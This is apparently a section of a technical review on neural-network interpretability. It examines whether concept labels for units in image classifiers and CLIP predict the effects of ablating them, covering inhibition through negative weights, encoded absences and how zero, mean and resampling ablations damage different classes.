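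The drop for the other group is puzzling. A unit that responds to both columns and foliage should still respond strongly when a foliage patch from its top 50 is pasted over a column. The rest of the original picture may explain the drop, since it may not have matched the new patch. The test measures only the unit's response. A similar swap that recorded the class scores would show whether both groups affect the network's answer through the unit.

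### Who decides what is unrelated?

All of these counts depend on a judgement about which concepts belong together. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs. The unit has one meaning if the concept is "mammal" and two if each species is a separate concept. Xu and colleagues similarly note that "airplane" and "airport" can count as two concepts or as one, "aviation". Mu and Andreas classified a unit for columns and chandeliers as polysemantic, although both are common in grand halls, and a unit for islands, grass and water as coherent. Someone else could reasonably have classified both units the other way.

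A more radical version of this objection is that the network may use concepts that people don't have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines concepts so that they need no natural human description, and describes what excites polysemantic units as unrelated "from a human perspective". The vertical-rails unit shows how this could happen. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seems like a list of unrelated things until someone looks at the pictures and notices the rails. Some of the 31% may have a common theme that nobody has noticed yet.

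This is a serious objection to any particular percentage, but it matters less for predicting edits. Readers use a label to predict damage to the classes they connect with it, so a theme shared by several classes helps only once someone has found and named it. If the cat-and-dog unit is called "mammal", readers will check both cats and dogs, but if it is called "cat", damage to dogs is an off-label effect, even if cats and dogs count as one concept.

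For planning an ablation of 4e:55, "cat faces, cat legs and car fronts" is a better label than "animals and vehicles", even though no single concept unites the list. The broader label covers everything known to excite the unit, but it also covers hundreds of other ImageNet classes, from goldfish to aircraft carriers.

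## Outgoing weights and inhibition: what a unit does that its label does not describe

Editing a unit affects the network's output through the unit's outgoing weights, but a concept label describes only what excites the unit. Even a label that lists everything known to excite a unit, such as "cat faces, cat legs and car fronts" for 4e:55, can therefore lead to a wrong prediction about an edit. For example, a unit that responds to exactly one concept can still raise the score of one class and lower the score of another.

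### A snout unit that favours whippets over pugs

In the last layer before the class scores, each unit adds its activation times a weight to the logit of every class:

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_u w_{ku}\,a_u(x)$$

Setting unit $u$ to zero therefore changes the logit of class $k$ by exactly

$$\Delta z_k = -w_{ku}\,a_u(x)$$

In networks that average each activation map before this step, as ResNets do, $a_u(x)$ is the unit's average over its map.

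Suppose a unit responds only to dog snouts, and more strongly to long ones. Its weight is 0.5 to "whippet" and −0.4 to "pug". Training could plausibly produce the negative weight, since a long snout is good evidence against a pug. With invented activations and leads, ablating the unit does the following:

| Photograph | Activation | Change in "whippet" | Change in "pug" | Lead of the correct class before | Lead after |
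|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whippet | 8 | −4 | +3.2 | 6 | −1.2 |
| Pug | 3 | −1.5 | +1.2 | −2 | 0.7 |

The network now gets the whippet wrong and the pug right. An experimenter relying on the label "snout" would probably have expected it to do worse on both breeds, since pugs have snouts too. The negative weight also contributes to the error on the whippet. The whippet's lead shrinks by 7.2, and 3.2 of that comes from the rise in "pug". Without that rise, "whippet" would still lead by 2.

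A class can gain even when all the weights are positive, because the prediction depends only on differences between logits:

$$\Delta(z_j - z_k) = -(w_{ju} - w_{ku})\,a_u(x)$$

If the unit's weight to "pug" were 0.3, ablating the unit would lower the "pug" score on the pug photograph by 0.9 and the "whippet" score by 1.5, so "pug" would still gain 0.6 relative to "whippet". To predict an edit's effect on a class, one needs to know how strongly the unit supports both that class and its competitors.

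### Units further from the class scores

For a unit in an earlier layer, the change passes through other layers before it reaches the logits. A common approximation replaces the weight with a gradient, which measures how much the logit changes per tiny change in the activation:

$$\Delta z_k \approx -\sum_p a_u(x,p)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_u(x,p)}$$

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) tested a related approximation. For 20 random classes and every ImageNet validation photograph, the researchers multiplied each activation in a layer by its gradient, summed the products, and compared the total with the actual logit. In several networks, the two correlated almost perfectly for most layers. The correlation fell sharply when they used the input pixels instead of a layer's activations, and batch normalization also weakened it.

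However, an accurate total doesn't guarantee an accurate figure for each unit. Suppose a later unit receives 3 from one unit and −2 from another, so that its activation is $\max(0, 3-2) = 1$. Activation times gradient assigns 3 to the first input and −2 to the second, which adds up to 1. This predicts that removing the positive input will lower the activation by 3, but the activation drops by only 1 because ReLU's output can't go below zero. The prediction is less accurate here because the approximation works best for small changes, and ablating a strongly active unit is a large change.

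### The trade-sign unit

Zhou and colleagues ablated a trade-sign unit in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Removing it damaged classification of "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle", which all usually carry lettering. Someone going by the label would probably have predicted damage to ImageNet's classes for bakeries, barbershops and tobacco shops, where most people would look for trade signs, but none of these is among the three classes that Zhou and colleagues single out.

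Shopfronts may excite the unit as much as ambulances do. A class loses accuracy only if its photographs activate the unit, the later layers use that activation as evidence for the class, and the class's lead over the next one is small enough for the edit to erase. The label is evidence only about the first condition. Zhou and colleagues don't report the unit's outgoing weights, so their results don't show which condition the shopfronts failed to meet.

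The label better predicted the effect of removing another unit in the same network, which responds to wheels. Wheels are an important part of all three classes that its removal harmed most. Labels may predict the effects of edits best when the concept helps define a class, as wheels do for vehicles, and less well when the concept only tends to appear in images of that class.

Negative weights could also explain why a few classes gained slightly from ablations, but the evidence for this is thin. Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful link between the classes that gained and the ablated units, unlike the clear link between pugs and snouts. A small gain may also amount to only one or two more photographs classified correctly.

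### Units that respond to something missing

Negative weights also connect units to each other, so one unit can suppress another. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, use this to define an encoded absence. A unit $v$ encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation:

$$a_v\big([x, C=1]\big) < a_v\big([x, C=0]\big)$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is missing, and the rest of the image, $x$, stays the same.

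Two ingredients are enough to build such a unit. It needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and something that keeps it active when the concept is missing. The positive input can come from another concept, from an average over the previous layer or from the bias. For example, a unit could combine reddish fur with the absence of a spaniel's snout:

$$a_v = \max(0,\; a_{\text{fur}} - a_{\text{snout}})$$

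If the fur unit fires at 5 on both an Irish setter and a reddish spaniel, and the snout unit fires at 6 on the spaniel only, then $v$ fires at 5 on the setter and at 0 on the spaniel.

The most activating images would show setters, and a labelling method might well call $v$ "reddish fur". Ablating $v$ removes support only from setters, because $v$ was already at zero on the spaniel, although the label suggests that the ablation should harm recognition of both breeds. Ablating the snout unit raises $v$ from 0 to 5 on spaniel photographs, so $v$ starts to supply evidence for a setter.

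Looking at more top images would not reveal the spaniel's role, because the images that activate $v$ most are the ones without a spaniel's snout. Attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an output, have the same problem when researchers apply them to setter photographs, because a missing snout has no pixels to highlight. Using the full range of activations doesn't help much either if the values are recorded after the ReLU, because, as Hesse and colleagues point out, an image that suppresses the unit and an unrelated image then both give zero.

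They propose two remedies. One is to look for images or patches that minimise the unit's activation before the ReLU. The other, non-target attribution, computes the attribution for one class on photographs of other classes. In a photograph of a spaniel, for example, the snout's pixels would get a negative value for "Irish setter".

Hesse and colleagues tested ordinary and non-target attribution on a small network trained to tell whether an image contains a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had positive weights from red and blue and a negative weight from green. Ordinary attribution highlighted only the red and blue pixels, while non-target attribution highlighted the green one.

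Hamblin and colleagues had already raised two objections to minimising activation. A network gains nothing from a large negative value that ReLU then discards, so the most suppressing image may reveal little about what the negative weights are for. Such images are also hard to interpret. In an experiment, people could learn to predict a unit's most suppressing images from its most exciting ones for units in the first layer of InceptionV1, but not for units in later layers.

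They recommend studying images that both excite and suppress a unit, because in those images the negative weights prevent a false alarm. For example, a banana detector needs negative weights to keep it from activating on a duck's bill. They also warn that, under superposition, unrelated features that share units can produce large positive and negative inputs that cancel, even if the image contains nothing relevant to the unit.

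### Suppression in ImageNet networks

Hesse and colleagues created such a conflict by pasting patches that suppress a channel into photographs that excite it. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation over all channels.

| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
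|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating for the channel | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating for the channel | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered the average far more than random patches did, so the damage to the picture can't explain the drop. They also lowered the activation more than random patches did in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which was tested with a different measure. The drop was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer.

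These counts probably make suppression look more important than it is. Hesse and colleagues chose the patches for their low activation, so we would expect pasting them to have a detectable effect. The averages also include values from before the ReLU, and the VGG19 average became negative with larger patches. Part of the drop in VGG19 may therefore come from strongly negative values in the patched corner that the ReLU sets to zero before they reach the next layer.

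The experiment also included the compositional labels of Mu and Andreas, some of which contain NOT. Pasting in the concept that follows NOT lowered the activation in VGG19 only from 2.53 to 2.51, compared with a random patch. NOT in these labels means that the unit's active region doesn't overlap with the concept, which doesn't show whether the concept suppresses the unit, so it is usually wrong to read "NOT water" as meaning that water turns the unit off.

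To test whether suppression changes the network's classifications, Hesse and colleagues used the photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. For each one, they identified the most important channel and the eight patches that activated it least, then pasted those patches along the photograph's border. The classification changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of this effect probably doesn't come from suppression, because a patch showing another animal is also evidence for that animal. When they allowed only changes that did not raise any unit's activation, the classification changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

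The second comparison is more reliable, and it shows a modest effect of about 5 photographs in 100. Hesse and colleagues consider this estimate conservative because the patches targeted a single channel. However, they edited the photographs and didn't ablate any of these channels.

In one example from Hesse and colleagues, a ResNet-50 channel that was important for Border collies was suppressed most by patches from Leonbergers, another long-haired breed. Removing the channel might therefore take away a signal that separates the two breeds, a more specific role than a label like "collie face" describes. The examples are only illustrative, since the paper shows three channels and three hand-picked patches out of eight for each. The full sets of eight for two of the channels contained several unrelated concepts.

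### A shortcut with two routes

An experiment on skin lesion images shows why it matters whether a network uses a feature's presence or its absence as evidence. In one public collection, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions, so a network can learn to detect the patch instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this flaw by adding a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They trained networks with a penalty for relying on the patch, then tested them on images without patches and on images where only malignant lesions had one.

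| Training | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches on malignant images only |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty on the patch's attribution to the correct output, "benign" | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty on its attribution to both outputs | 81% | 59% |

The patch can shift the prediction towards "benign" by raising that output or by lowering the "malignant" output, and both change the gap between the two outputs in the same way. The usual penalty prevents only the first. Under this penalty, the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one. Penalising both effects raised recognition of malignant lesions with a patch to 43%.

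Hesse and colleagues conclude that their penalty removes the bias, since 81% is what a network trained without patches achieves. This conclusion seems too strong, because a patch still halved the share of malignant lesions that the network recognised. The extra benefit of penalising both routes also varied when they repeated the test with patches on malignant images. It was 18 points with a weaker bias in the training data and 4 points with a vision transformer. Still, the result suggests that editing only the units that support "benign" could leave much of the shortcut in place.

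### Describing a unit by its effect on the output

Almost all the labels discussed so far are input-based explanations, which leave out the unit's effect on the output. For the snout unit, the input-based explanation is "dog snouts, especially long ones" and the output-based one is "towards whippet and away from pug". Both are correct, but a reader can't work out one from the other. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the restriction to input-based explanations as perhaps the biggest limitation of their evaluation framework.

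Output-based explanations are harder to write for most units. In the last layer, a unit's list of outgoing weights is a complete explanation, though with a thousand classes it has a thousand entries. In earlier layers, the same change to a unit can have different effects on different photographs, because the result also depends on the activations of other units.

The two kinds of explanation also need different experiments. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* points out that ablation studies measure which neurons a network relies on without testing whether the neurons' descriptions are right. Its own test checks a description against the unit's activation, but doesn't measure whether the network relies on that unit.

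*Circuit Insights* (2025) describes units in language models by both what activates them and how they affect the output. It gives a language model the words that activate a unit and the words that the unit promotes or suppresses, and has it briefly describe both. Vision networks usually have no output vocabulary. CLIP is an exception because it places images and texts in the same space, so researchers can describe in words the direction in which a unit moves the output.

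### Second-order effects in CLIP

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, used this to describe neurons in a vision transformer. The direct contribution of these neurons to the output is negligible. Ablating a single neuron reveals little either, because many neurons store the same information and later layers partly compensate for the loss. They therefore calculated what each neuron contributes through the attention heads of later layers, which they call its second-order effect. In simplified notation,

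$$\phi_u(x) = \sum_h \sum_p \big(a_u(x,p)\,\alpha_h(x,p)\big)\,\big(P\,W_h\,w_u\big)$$

where $\alpha_h(x,p)$ is how much head $h$ attends to position $p$, $w_u$ is the list of weights leading out of the neuron, $W_h$ is the transformation that the head applies and $P$ projects the result into the space shared with text. This is again an activation times an outgoing weight, except that the result is a direction in that space and not a change to one logit.

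Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction per neuron described it well. Gandelsman and colleagues then approximated that direction as a weighted sum of texts, with positive and negative weights. One neuron had positive weights for a wooden sled and a wooden cutting board, and a negative weight for a syringe with a surgical mask. Another had positive weights for stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and yachts. The texts with negative weights provide information that a neuron's top images can't. However, the texts overlap in meaning, so a negative weight may only correct for another text that is too broad.

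The second-order effect, which describes what a neuron sends to the output, can also greatly overstate the harm an edit will do. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. When they edited the neurons by replacing the activations themselves with their averages, accuracy fell only to 52.3%. They attribute the difference to later layers partly compensating for the edit.

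They tested the descriptions by using them to fool CLIP. To get a picture of a dog misclassified as a deer, they selected the 100 neurons that did most to separate the two classes and looked for other concepts that these neurons pushed towards "deer". A language model then wrote captions that combined a dog with these concepts, and an image generator made pictures from the captions. The table shows how many pictures out of 100 fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs.

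| Picture and wrong answer | Random neurons | Words similar to the wrong class | Descriptions from ablation effects | Descriptions from second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog as deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird as frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship as automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Ship as truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Horse as automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 |

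This improves on Mu and Andreas's pasted igloo, for which they reported no success rate. The descriptions from second-order effects did best on all five tasks, although their lead on birds and frogs is within the variation between runs. Choosing words only for their association in CLIP with the wrong class worked less well, so the neurons' second meanings carry extra information about the output. Most attempts still failed. Because each picture drew on 100 neurons at once, the test supports the descriptions as a group more than the description of any one neuron.

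### One neuron, several outputs

A single output direction can be too simple to describe a neuron's effect. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied a convolutional version of CLIP in which several attention heads read the last layer's neurons in parallel. They split each neuron's contribution by head. Reducing every neuron to one output direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, but giving each neuron one direction per head kept it at 70.7%.

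One neuron, for example, contributed most on images of butterflies, but through one particular head it contributed most on images of clothing with butterflies on it. Ablating the neuron removes all of these contributions. Splitting a neuron's contributions by head doesn't fully separate its meanings, since Bu and Gandelsman found that many neuron-head pairs still respond to unrelated images.

A more recent method describes features by editing activations. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) show a blank white image to a model that answers questions about pictures, add one feature (a direction in activation space, not a single neuron) to the activations of its vision component, and ask the model what it sees. One feature had been described from its top images as "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but the edit produced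 a description of dense, intertwining branches with small berries. The first description probably included a bird only because birds sit on branches.

Descriptions of a feature's effect score worse on the usual measures than descriptions based on the images that activate it most. In Gemma 3, a picture generated from an effect description activated the feature more strongly than a random photograph 68% of the time, compared with 72% to 79% for descriptions based on top images. Combining the two methods raised this to between 79% and 84%. But these scores measure how well a description predicts what activates the feature, which puts descriptions of its effect at a disadvantage. None of the four scores that Ferrando and colleagues report tests whether adding the feature to an ordinary photograph changes the model's answer in the way the description suggests.

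## How the choice of edit changes what is damaged

Researchers who report removing a unit may have zeroed its output, zeroed its incoming weights, or replaced its activation with a typical value or with its value on another photograph. These edits can damage different classes even when the unit, its label and its outgoing weights are the same.

Edits to a unit differ in what they damage because each relies on a different assumption about the unit's neutral value, the activation that would give later layers no evidence about the photograph.

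| Edit | New activation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the output | 0 | The unit is silent when its concept is missing |
| Zero the incoming weights and bias | 0, unless a later step shifts it | As above, and nothing shifts the value afterwards |
| Mean replacement | The unit's average over many images | The average is a typical value |
| Peak-centred ablation | The unit's most common value | The unit has one resting value |
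| Resampling | The unit's value on another image | A value from one image fits with the other units' values on a different image |
| Amplification | A multiple of the normal value | Later layers respond sensibly to unusually strong activity |
| Editing at some positions only | Any of the above, in part of the map | The edited part fits with the unedited part around it |

### A wheel unit with a mean of 6

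Suppose a "wheel" unit in the last layer before the class scores fires at 15 on the fifth of all photographs that show wheels. On another three fifths, including all the beagles, it rests at 5. On the last fifth, including sunglasses, other units suppress it to 0 because round lenses could be mistaken for wheels. The unit's mean is

$$0.2 \times 15 + 0.6 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 6$$

The neuron's outgoing weights are 0.5 to "bicycle", 0.4 to "beagle" and zero to every other class. All these numbers are invented. The table shows how far the correct class leads its closest rival. That rival is "bicycle" for the sunglasses and a class with zero weight for the other two. A negative lead means a wrong answer.

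| Photograph | Unedited | Set to 0 | Set to the mean, 6 | Set to the most common value, 5 | Set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 4 | −3.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Beagle | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Sunglasses | 2 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Every edit makes the network misclassify the bicycle, as expected from the label, but the other errors depend on the edit. Zeroing the unit also makes it misclassify beagles, although the unit responds to them no more than to most other photographs. The unit's resting value of 5 adds 2 to the "beagle" logit, and the network can't classify beagles correctly without that addition. The added 2 carries no information about the photograph, so adding 2 to the bias for "beagle" would have the same effect.

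Replacing the unit's activation with its mean does not harm beagle recognition, but it adds false evidence of a wheel to images of sunglasses, where the unit had been inactive. Setting the unit to 3 damages only bicycle recognition. An experimenter who only zeroed the unit might conclude that it has a second function involving dogs, and one who only used the mean might conclude that it helps recognise sunglasses.

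Resampling, which takes the new value from a randomly chosen photograph, makes the network misclassify the bicycle and the sunglasses four times out of five and the beagle one time in five.

Amplifying the neuron by doubling its activation does not change the output for the sunglasses, where the activation is zero. But it adds 7.5 to the "bicycle" score of every photograph with wheels, which could make the model classify pickup trucks as bicycles.

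Editing only part of a convolutional unit's activation map can also add a pattern that wasn't in the photograph. If the unit's activation is 5 everywhere and an experimenter sets one patch to zero, the next layer receives a map with a sharp edge around that patch.

### Zeroing before or after batch normalization

Zeroing a unit's output and zeroing its incoming weights and bias can have different effects when a network applies batch normalization between the convolution and the ReLU. This step turns the convolution's result $c$ into

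$$y = \gamma\,\frac{c - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the unit's mean and standard deviation, estimated during training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. Zeroing the incoming weights and bias sets $c$ to 0, so $y$ becomes $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sigma$. With $\mu = -3$, $\sigma = 2$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, that is 4. The ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the "removed" unit now fires at 4 at every position of every photograph. Zeroing the unit after normalization makes it silent. The two edits agree only if $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sigma$ is zero or negative, because the ReLU then turns it into 0.

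Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to the five convolutional layers of their AlexNet and compared how much ablating units damaged the worst-hit class in the new network and the original. They concluded that batch normalization reduces the class information in each unit. The comparison is fair only if ablated units output zero in both networks. Otherwise, some of the difference could come from constant outputs that the edit left behind.

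### When zero is the better choice, and when the mean is

Morcos and colleagues ablated increasing numbers of units in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing each unit's activation with either zero or its mean. Mean replacement did significantly more damage, so they used zero in all their other experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that a ReLU unit can output exactly zero on many images, which makes zero a common input to later layers. The mean may be a value the unit rarely takes, as in the wheel example, where no photograph produces a 6.

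Setting some transformer activations to zero does more damage than setting them to their means. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few activations that are far larger than the rest and nearly the same for every input. In a large CLIP vision transformer, setting the two largest to zero significantly lowered accuracy on ImageNet, but setting them to their means hardly changed it. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, setting such activations to zero lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%.

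*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali et al., 2026) found that zeroing the four largest activations in a small vision transformer lowered accuracy from 71.88% to 59.38%, while zeroing four random ones left it at 71.72%. These large activations are extreme versions of the wheel unit's resting value. The network depends on these constant values, but the damage from zeroing them is not evidence that they represent anything in the picture.

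The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less when a unit's mean activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two edits in language models. In five models with mean activations near zero, the accuracy drops from the two edits correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the means often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

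### Four replacements in a vision transformer

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak-centred ablation and compared it with zero, mean and resampling ablation. They suggest that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant to it. On this view, an ablation does damage both by removing information and by moving the network away from its usual states, and the second kind of damage should grow with the distance between the replacement value and the default. Peak-centred ablation estimates the default by sorting a neuron's activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest one.

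The experiments covered three language models and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The ViT-B/16 experiment measured accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs after ablating randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers, using three different random selections.

| Replacement for half of the neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 80.3% |
| Zero | 48.7% ± 2.5 |
| Mean | 48.7% ± 5.4 |
| Most common value | 47.7% ± 3.6 |
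| Value on an image of random pixels | 39.3% ± 1.8 |

The first three replacements did about equally well, and the choice of neurons to ablate mattered more than the choice among these replacements. With 90% of the neurons ablated, accuracy was 0.5% or lower for all four methods. In the two language models that predict the next word, peak-centred ablation did slightly less damage than the other methods when half of the neurons were ablated.

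The choice of edit may still matter for labelled units in a convolutional network. Most of the attention neurons in this study had activations spread roughly symmetrically around zero, so their mean and most common values were both close to zero. A unit's activation after a ReLU can't be negative, so its mean is above zero unless the unit never fires. Pochinkov and colleagues also measured only overall accuracy, and two edits that result in the same overall accuracy could damage different classes. The extra damage from resampling is partly due to the use of random pixels, which may produce activations that photographs rarely do.

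### Lost information and false information

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) makes a similar distinction between deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. In the wheel example, deletion causes at least part of the damage to bicycles, while the damage that mean replacement does to sunglasses is entirely spoofing.

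They try to isolate deletion by searching for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\,a),\, f(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(x;a)$ is the network's output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this is from the original output $f(x)$. Fixing the component at any constant deletes all the information it carried about the input, so if setting it to zero does more damage than setting it to $a^*$, the extra damage must come from spoofing. The same argument applies to random resampling, which also deletes all of this information.

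Li and Janson tested this in GPT-2 on sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage from the usual edits therefore came from spoofing. But the components were attention heads and whole processing blocks of a language model, and the share could be quite different for single units in an image classifier. The best constant also depends on the images used to find it, and it may still cause some spoofing.

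Mean replacement can do severe damage in vision networks too. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) looked for the most important filters in the classifier Inception-v3, using a score that accounts for interactions between filters. Removing the top 30 effectively destroyed the network's accuracy on ImageNet. According to Li and Janson, Ghorbani and Zou removed components by replacing them with their means. This result isn't directly comparable with experiments that zero units, because the edit, the network and the choice of units all differ.

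### Doors on buildings but not in the sky

Image generators make the effects of an edit visible. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, edited generators that had learned to produce pictures of scenes, such as churches and conference rooms. They forced a set of units $U$ off by setting them to zero, or on by setting them to a high constant, and measured how much of the picture showed a concept $c$ in each case. The difference is the average causal effect:

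$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\big]$$

where $s_c$ is 1 at positions that show the concept and 0 elsewhere, and the averages run over positions and generated pictures. They divide the result by the concept's usual area, so that rare and common concepts are comparable. If trees normally cover 20% of the pictures, and cover 30% with the units on and 10% with them off, the effect is $(0.3 - 0.1)/0.2 = 1$. The measure combines two edits, so a high value could come mostly from adding trees or mostly from removing them.

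Bau and colleagues (2020) chose units by their labels. Zeroing 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree area but left the buildings. To add doors to pictures of churches, they raised the activations of the 20 units that best matched doors to the thresholds used for labelling, one position at a time. New doors appeared easily on buildings, especially where there was a window, but almost never in trees or in the sky. Each door's size and style suited the building, although the edit was the same every time.

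Like the tree experiment, this one supports the labels, because the predicted object appeared. But the label "door" is not enough to predict that the edit will work on a wall and fail in the sky, because the result also depends on the other units' activations. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues traced the edit through the generator and found that it changed later layers more near buildings than near trees or sky. They did not establish how the later layers suppress the door.

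How easily an object could be removed also depended on the scene. Zeroing 20 units removed most of the people, curtains and windows from pictures of conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that, for a generator, chairs are essential to a conference room and windows to a bedroom. Redundant units are another possible explanation. In a generator of living rooms, 65 units in one layer matched sofas, so zeroing 20 of them would leave 45.

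The units for the conference rooms were chosen by their causal effect instead of their labels. The search starts from each unit's IoU with the concept, then adjusts how strongly to edit each unit so as to maximise the causal effect $\delta_{U\to c}$ while keeping the edit small. The final set can therefore leave out a unit that matches chairs closely in favour of one that matches them less well but affects them more. The set also depends on the type of edit, since a unit that has a large effect when forced on may have little effect when set to zero.

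### States that no photograph produces

A replacement value can be normal for the unit and still be abnormal in combination with the values of other units. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose two units' activations, measured from their averages, always lie within a circle of radius $r$. One image gives $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. Copying the first unit's value into the second image gives $(r, r)$, at a distance of

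$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

from the centre, which is outside the circle. The only exception is when the possible states fill a box aligned with the units, so that every combination of values is allowed. Real units rarely vary so independently. For example, a wheel unit and a tyre unit tend to be active together, and copying only the wheel unit's value into a photograph of a beagle would separate them.

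Such a state does no harm if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that plays no role on ordinary inputs. Suppose a later unit computes

$$a_v = \max(0,\; a_{\text{tyre}} - a_{\text{wheel}})$$

and the wheel unit is at least as active as the tyre unit on every training photograph. Then $v$ is always at zero, and training on classification errors never adjusts its outgoing weights, because the adjustment is proportional to $a_v$. One of these weights might happen to be 0.5 to "bagel". If the tyre unit fires at 12 on a bicycle, zeroing the wheel unit raises $v$ from 0 to 12 and adds 6 to "bagel". Accuracy on bicycles may then fall as the label predicts, but partly through a connection that the unedited network never uses.

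Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences, so they did not change the models' answers until someone edited the models. Many edits then produced the expected answer only because of a planted pathway. Distance from the model's natural states was a poor indicator of which edits relied on one. In one task, those edits were often closer to natural states than other successful edits.

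It is less clear how often this happens in models where nothing has been planted. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one kind of edit, which the researchers had optimised to change the answer while avoiding the directions the model normally uses. The check could miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range but the combination of their values is abnormal.

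Zeroing units can leave the quality of a network's images almost unchanged, or even improve it. *GAN Dissection* measured this with a standard realism score, where lower is better. Zeroing 20 random units changed the score only from 43.16 to 43.17, while zeroing 20 units that produced visible flaws improved it to 27.14. The random units may have been nearly inactive, however, so their result doesn't show that zero is neutral for a unit with a high resting value.

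If zeroing a wheel unit lowers accuracy on beagles, the unit may be polysemantic and respond to something in beagle photographs. But the "beagle" score may also depend on the unit's resting value, or the edit may have activated a hidden pathway. A single type of edit can't distinguish these explanations. Setting the unit to the value it usually takes on photographs without wheels or dogs would test whether the resting value matters. If accuracy on beagles recovers, the damage came from removing that constant value. If it doesn't, a second function becomes more likely, but ruling out a hidden pathway takes further controls.

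## Tests that catch off-label effects

Zeroing a unit labeled "wheel" can also make a network worse at recognizing beagles. Six checks help the experimenter notice such damage and find its cause, and none requires retraining the network.

| Check | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Write down the classes that the label predicts before editing | The experimenter connected the label with the damage afterwards |
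| Record the drop for every class | The average hides severe damage to a few classes |
| Edit on photographs that lack the labelled concept | The unit also matters for something else |
| Compare with random units and random directions | Any edit of this size would do the same damage |
| Look for a double dissociation | The damaged classes are easy to damage in general |
| Repeat with another type of edit and several strengths | The damage comes from the replacement value |

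### Scoring an edit

Once the experimenter has fixed the set $S$ of classes that the label predicts, a simple specificity score is the mean drop on those classes minus the mean drop on the rest:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S}\Delta_k \;-\; \frac{1}{K-|S|}\sum_{k \notin S}\Delta_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes. In the invented wheel example, the three predicted vehicle classes lost an average of 12 points. The table shows how the score depends on what happens to the other classes.

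| Effect on the other 997 classes | Their mean drop | Specificity score | Largest off-label drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Beagles lose 14 points | 0.01 | 11.99 | 14 |
| Beagles fall from 60% to 0% | 0.06 | 11.94 | 60 |
| Every class loses 2 points | 2 | 10 | 2 |

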